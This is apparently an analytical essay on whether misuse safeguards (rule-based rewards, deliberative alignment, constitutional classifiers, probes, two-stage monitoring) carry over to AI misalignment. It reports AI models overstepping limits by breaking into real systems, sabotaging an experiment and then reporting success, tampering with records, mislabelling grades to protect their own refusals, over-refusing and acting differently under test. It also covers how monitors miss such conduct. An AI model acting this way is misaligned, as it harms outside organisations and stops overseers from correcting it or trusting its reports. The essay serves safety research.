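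Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer protection laws, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide or violence. Arizona says the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states coordinated the suits, used the same counsel and filed large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the suits are not eight independent investigations. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

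OpenAI answered the eight states that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, which include limits on content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The average is not very reassuring, because the study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. If 95 of 100 teenagers spend five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spend three hours, the average is still under 14 minutes.

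### A gap, product pressure or late knowledge

The April 2025 release process had a gap that fits the division between the two kinds of safety work. Superalignment's founders had left overreliance to the teams handling current products. Those teams' investigators looked for criminals and propagandists, and the tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. Neither covered an honest user whom the model flattered into a delusion. OpenAI did have people studying emotional reliance, but they had no test in the release process and no authority to stop a launch. Moving them to a different team would not have given them either.

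Product goals mattered too, since the company preferred evidence that users liked HH to its own testers' judgement. Yet the team it overruled was Model Behavior, so the episode does not show product managers overruling both safeguards and alignment. The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for October 2025, when OpenAI knew the risks and had a safer model, which some users found cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That same month, Altman said that OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions, a claim Adler challenged. Neither statement proves that OpenAI weakened a particular protection to meet the target. Fortune (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who had once worked at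 Meta, was leading its mental health initiative that November. Unlike many safety staff, she had the authority to change products, but she also had a reason to want people to use them.

OpenAI was certainly late to act on what it knew. It had Krueger's warnings from 2020, published research on sycophancy and, by 2025, a written rule telling its models to avoid it. An earlier test might have caught HH's sycophancy. But managers could have set aside a bad score, as they did the testers' doubts, because the rules at the time did not normally block a launch for faults of this kind. The most likely explanation combines all three: OpenAI had not turned what researchers knew into a test that could stop a release, so managers decided based on the usage figures.

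The case does not support the claim that safeguards work crowded out alignment research, since nobody reports that either group lost people or chips to the other. It also drew attention only because the launch went badly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and testers may have had doubts about some that caused no trouble. A record of every such objection and what happened after each launch would show whether the warning managers ignored was unusually clear or much like the others.

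## Experiments with tools built for misuse and applied to misalignment

Before Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team, she helped develop a way of training chatbots to follow a content policy. Her co-authors included Johannes Heidecke, who later led OpenAI's safety systems team, and Joshua Achiam, who later led its mission alignment team. So people on both the trust-and-safety and alignment sides had worked on the same methods. It is a separate question whether a method built to stop a malicious user also restrains a misaligned model, and experiments are better evidence on that than job titles or reorganisations.

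### Adding a content policy to the reward

At OpenAI, people who ranked answers filled the gaps in their instructions with their own views, an old problem in moderation. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes labellers who favoured answers on self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help a user in another country. In an early run, the labellers had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, and the resulting model refused every harmless request in the test set.

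Mu and colleagues instead split the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology. A second model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The chatbot's reward during training is then

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where p is the user's prompt and c is a candidate answer. R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, which here judges only helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a feature of the answer, usually the grader's probability for one proposition, and wᵢ is the weight on that feature.

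Suppose a user wants help writing a threatening letter to a neighbour. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for judging the user and −3 for complying. The table applies these weights to invented scores for three possible answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Rule-based part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | 2.0 | 0.95 × (−3) = −2.85 | −0.85 |
| Declines briefly | 0.5 | 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 | 2.46 |
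| Declines and scolds the user | 0.5 | 1.96 − 0.90 × 1.5 = 0.61 | 1.11 |

Helpfulness alone would have favoured the letter. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated sets of good and bad answers and penalised any pair in which the better answer did not outscore the worse one by at least 1. The penalty is max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better)). In the example, the brief refusal beats the scolding one by 1.35, so that pair adds no penalty. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

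They compared three ways of training a large model, and experienced team members judged the answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab/(a + b).

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

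By this average, human safety labels did worse than no safety training, because F1 penalizes needless refusals as much as forbidden answers. On safety alone, measured on 790 unsafe requests from real chatbot users, human labels did best. The model trained on them avoided forbidden content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 69% for the one trained only for helpfulness. A company worried about pathogens might reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels and accept its needless refusals.

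The method depends on a grader that can check each proposition by reading the answer. Even simple propositions required a capable model, as the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. A coding agent that has disabled a test can write a polite, clear and apparently honest report, and a grader that sees only the report would give it a high score. Mu and colleagues limit their claim to policies that developers can specify well, which leaves out much of what alignment researchers worry about.

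### Teaching the model the policy itself

Under rule-based rewards, a model has to infer the policy from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a four-step method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the policy and trains it to reason through that text before answering.

1. OpenAI trains the model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related requests together with the relevant policy text, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that also has the policy filters the results.
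3. OpenAI removes the policy text from these examples and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the policy unprompted.
4. The reward model scores further answers, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking how to take payments that the police cannot trace. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. But o1 also reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4o does not do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policy.

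Despite the method's name, these results were about misuse. OpenAI tested whether the model obeyed a content policy when users tried to get around it, and "alignment" meant little more than that obedience. The method is more general, because a policy against deceiving the model's developer can go through the same four steps as a policy on weapons.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, applied the method to covert misbehaviour, a clear case of alignment researchers adopting a tool that a company had developed for content rules. It is hard to establish how well the method works, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 study as evidence that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

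Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 tests before training and in 1 of 100 afterwards. Training may have removed 90% of the tendency to misbehave. Or it may have taught the model to recognise 90% of the tests and behave well in those, while it still misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Both explanations fit the result, but in the second case the model would still misbehave 10% of the time in real work that didn't look like a test. This is less of a problem for refusals, because outsiders can send the released model a forbidden request and see whether it refuses.

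Anthropic's alignment researchers have worked on a similar idea, which they may have arrived at independently of OpenAI. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a May 2026 study by the team, found that teaching models the content of their specification improved how later alignment training generalised.

### Filters trained from written rules

Constitutional classifiers also start from a written policy, but they are filters separate from the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and forbid. On chemical weapons, for example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

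They then had a model without safety training write requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. They translated and reworded these examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and added harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. To change the policy, the engineers can edit the rules and generate the training data again, whereas a policy change at Facebook could mean collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

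One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each fragment of a word, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system cuts off the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which did not go through this human test, refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. Its drawbacks were tolerable. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed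 to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation that filtering requires. Testers had found ways past filters that judged requests and answers separately, so the new classifier reads each answer together with its request. Running it on all traffic would have taken 50% more computation than the old system, so they first screen exchanges with a linear probe. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

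| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier. It adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, if the 23.7% overhead from 2025 is a fair guide to the oldest system in the table. The evidence that it is the hardest to breach is weaker, because it rests on one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the oldest system's rate.

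Anthropic's alignment team had already reported in April 2024 that a simple probe could detect when a model with a deliberately implanted back door was about to behave dangerously. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on probes from 2016, so neither kind of safety team invented them. But the order of events fits Goldman's point that alignment research can help safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues wrote that developers could update the constitution to cover misalignment as well, but their two main experiments were about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' tests were also about weapons, although Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team works on both misuse and misalignment.

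### The arithmetic of monitoring

As with the detector for psychosis and mania, false alarms can outnumber real cases, and more so as real cases get rarer. Suppose 10 of a company's 10 million conversations are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor will flag 9 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

A second, more careful check can look at only the flagged conversations. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, the numbers change as follows.

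| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | |
| After the first check | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second check | 8.55 | about 100 | 1 in 13 |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, the first list would take about 830 hours to review and the second about nine. With the second list, the company misses an average of 1.45 of the 10 harmful conversations, compared with 1 for the first.

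The second check helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. If both checks misclassify vaccine research as weapons research, for example, most of the vaccine researchers will still be on the final list. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, which partly explains why the probe and classifier worked so well together.

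Anthropic has used a two-stage search to examine its own models' conduct. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

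The procedure itself works for both misuse and misalignment. But the first stage looked for web addresses, which are easy to recognise, so it would have missed a model that falsified a result without going online. An earlier search had missed the fourth incident because Anthropic had not realised that the model in those transcripts also had internet access.

### The missing examples

Measuring a detection rate like the 90% in the example requires known cases to test the monitor on. For misuse, a company can pay people to attack its model, collect the successful attacks and count how many the monitor catches. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 exchanges of this kind. Confirmed cases of serious misalignment are far scarcer, and a company can't get more just by hiring people.

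Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have caught two of them. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 9% to 99%. So if those monitors found five real cases next month, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to more than 50.

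Researchers partly get around this by making misaligned models themselves. The list from Anthropic's alignment team includes *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that researchers implanted. Researchers can then measure how often an auditing method succeeds, but only on faults that somebody thought to implant. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

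Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders struggle to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

### A misuse filter and a misaligned model

The same three incidents provide the most direct evidence that a safeguards tool can stop a misaligned model. Anthropic built the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 to stop users from getting help with hacking, and it found that they would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers would have done better than the new monitors designed for misalignment.

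Those monitors missed one incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network with no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated, and the monitor relied on that description and rated the actions as doing no real harm. A cyber classifier looks for attacks regardless of whether the model treats them as simulated.

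This is encouraging, but the classifiers would probably have blocked the permitted part of the exercise too. The task was to hack something, and testers turn such classifiers off so that they can run the test. Blocking every attack is not evidence that a filter can distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones. The filter would be more useful in ordinary work, where nobody has asked for an attack, so any attack is a sign of trouble. It would not stop the agent that disables a test, because disabling a test is not an attack.

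Filters also work only when they are running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. OpenAI had also left its monitoring off in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

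### Misbehaviour after safety training

If refusal training carried over well to misalignment, finished models should behave well as agents. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in 14 models from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They set each scenario in an invented workplace, had another model play the people there, and usually ran the scenario 20 times per model.

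In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up its records, including a line that shows a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, GPT-5.5 removed the line but later refused to rewrite board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. This is misuse, which developers designed refusal training to address. The training worked on a blatant request but failed when the fraud came as a series of small office tasks.

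In another scenario, which has no malicious user, a model is running experiments at an AI company and objects to one of them, but the project leader decides to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In one, it secretly made the experiment's change to a model ineffective, then reported a normal, successful run. The only other model to hide anything was Kimi K2.6, in one run. Most of the others sometimes interfered openly, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs. Training a model to decline forbidden requests gives it little guidance here, because the problem is that it refuses too readily and is dishonest about it.

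These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted this scenario mainly using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They may have missed a version that would have made another model fail. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output included a statement that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether suspecting a test made a difference.

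Their work on grading bears even more directly on the methods above, since rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment both rely on a model to score answers. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction to help distress other AI systems or assist with political surveillance. The grader only had to say whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct label was always no. The table shows how often two Claude graders gave the wrong label, depending on what they had been told the label would be used for.

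| Stated use of the label | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label will train such refusals away | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label will train such refusals away | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and the right answer were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence changed the label. In some of their written reasoning, the graders acknowledged the refusal and then explained why an honest label would do harm. Models from other companies made far fewer errors. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time when the correct label would train the refusals away. But Lynch and colleagues chose subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views, and other subjects might affect other models.

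A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined to. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time under the stricter definition. Under the original, looser definition, most graders abstained when given a formal option to do so, but the error rate was still as high as 26.7% for one model. Narrow questions like those Mu and colleagues used, such as whether an answer contains an apology, probably leave less room for these problems. A company has less reason to trust a model's scores when the conduct being graded bears on the model's values, as it often does in questions about alignment.

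Training aimed at the fault itself looks more promising. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they first stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

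### METR's judgement on what keeps the risk low

A company could reply that no single layer has to be reliable as long as the layers work together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this kind of case in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also considers such harm less likely to come from customers' use of the models than from use inside the company, where safeguards teams have traditionally had less to do.

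Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or the alignment training. On that view, the tools that safeguards teams had lent to alignment were not yet the main reason the risk was low.

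The review was an expert judgement, not a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Limited capability is also only a temporary protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. Automating research is a different ability from acting covertly, though both are likely to grow as models improve.

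### What transferred, and at what cost

The case for transfer is strongest for procedures. Companies have used training on a written policy and two-stage searches against both misuse and misalignment, with fairly small changes. This shows that companies have adopted these procedures, but it is weaker evidence that the procedures work, because nobody has a good estimate of how much misalignment either one prevents or finds. Classifiers transfer when a misaligned model does something a criminal might also ask for, such as breaking into a network, but they transfer poorly when the model does ordinary work dishonestly.

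Red teaming for misuse is very different from red teaming for misalignment. In Sharma and colleagues' competition, people attacked the model for money, and the organisers could check each success by comparing the answer with one from a model without safeguards. A tester looking for misalignment has to invent a situation in which the model might misbehave without being asked to. If the model doesn't misbehave, it may be well aligned, it may have recognised the test, or the tester may have chosen the wrong situation.

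None of these studies measures how much time sharing took from alignment researchers' other work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, including Jan Leike, who gave high-level guidance, and many engineers who built the infrastructure. The paper lists what each person did but not how long it took or what they would have worked on instead. The alignment team's publication list has nearly 80 entries, and by a rough count about one in ten is mainly about misuse. That share doesn't show how much effort went into misuse, because a paper might take two people a month or ten people a year.

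One commenter in the September 2025 exchange expected an hour of safeguards work to help with misalignment about as much as an hour of somewhat thoughtful alignment research. Checking this would require the missing data on hours worked and a measure of how much each project reduced misalignment. Compute use is better documented, and the classifiers now need about 3.5% of what the oldest version in the comparison used. Anthropic has not published how much of the saved compute, if any, went to alignment research.
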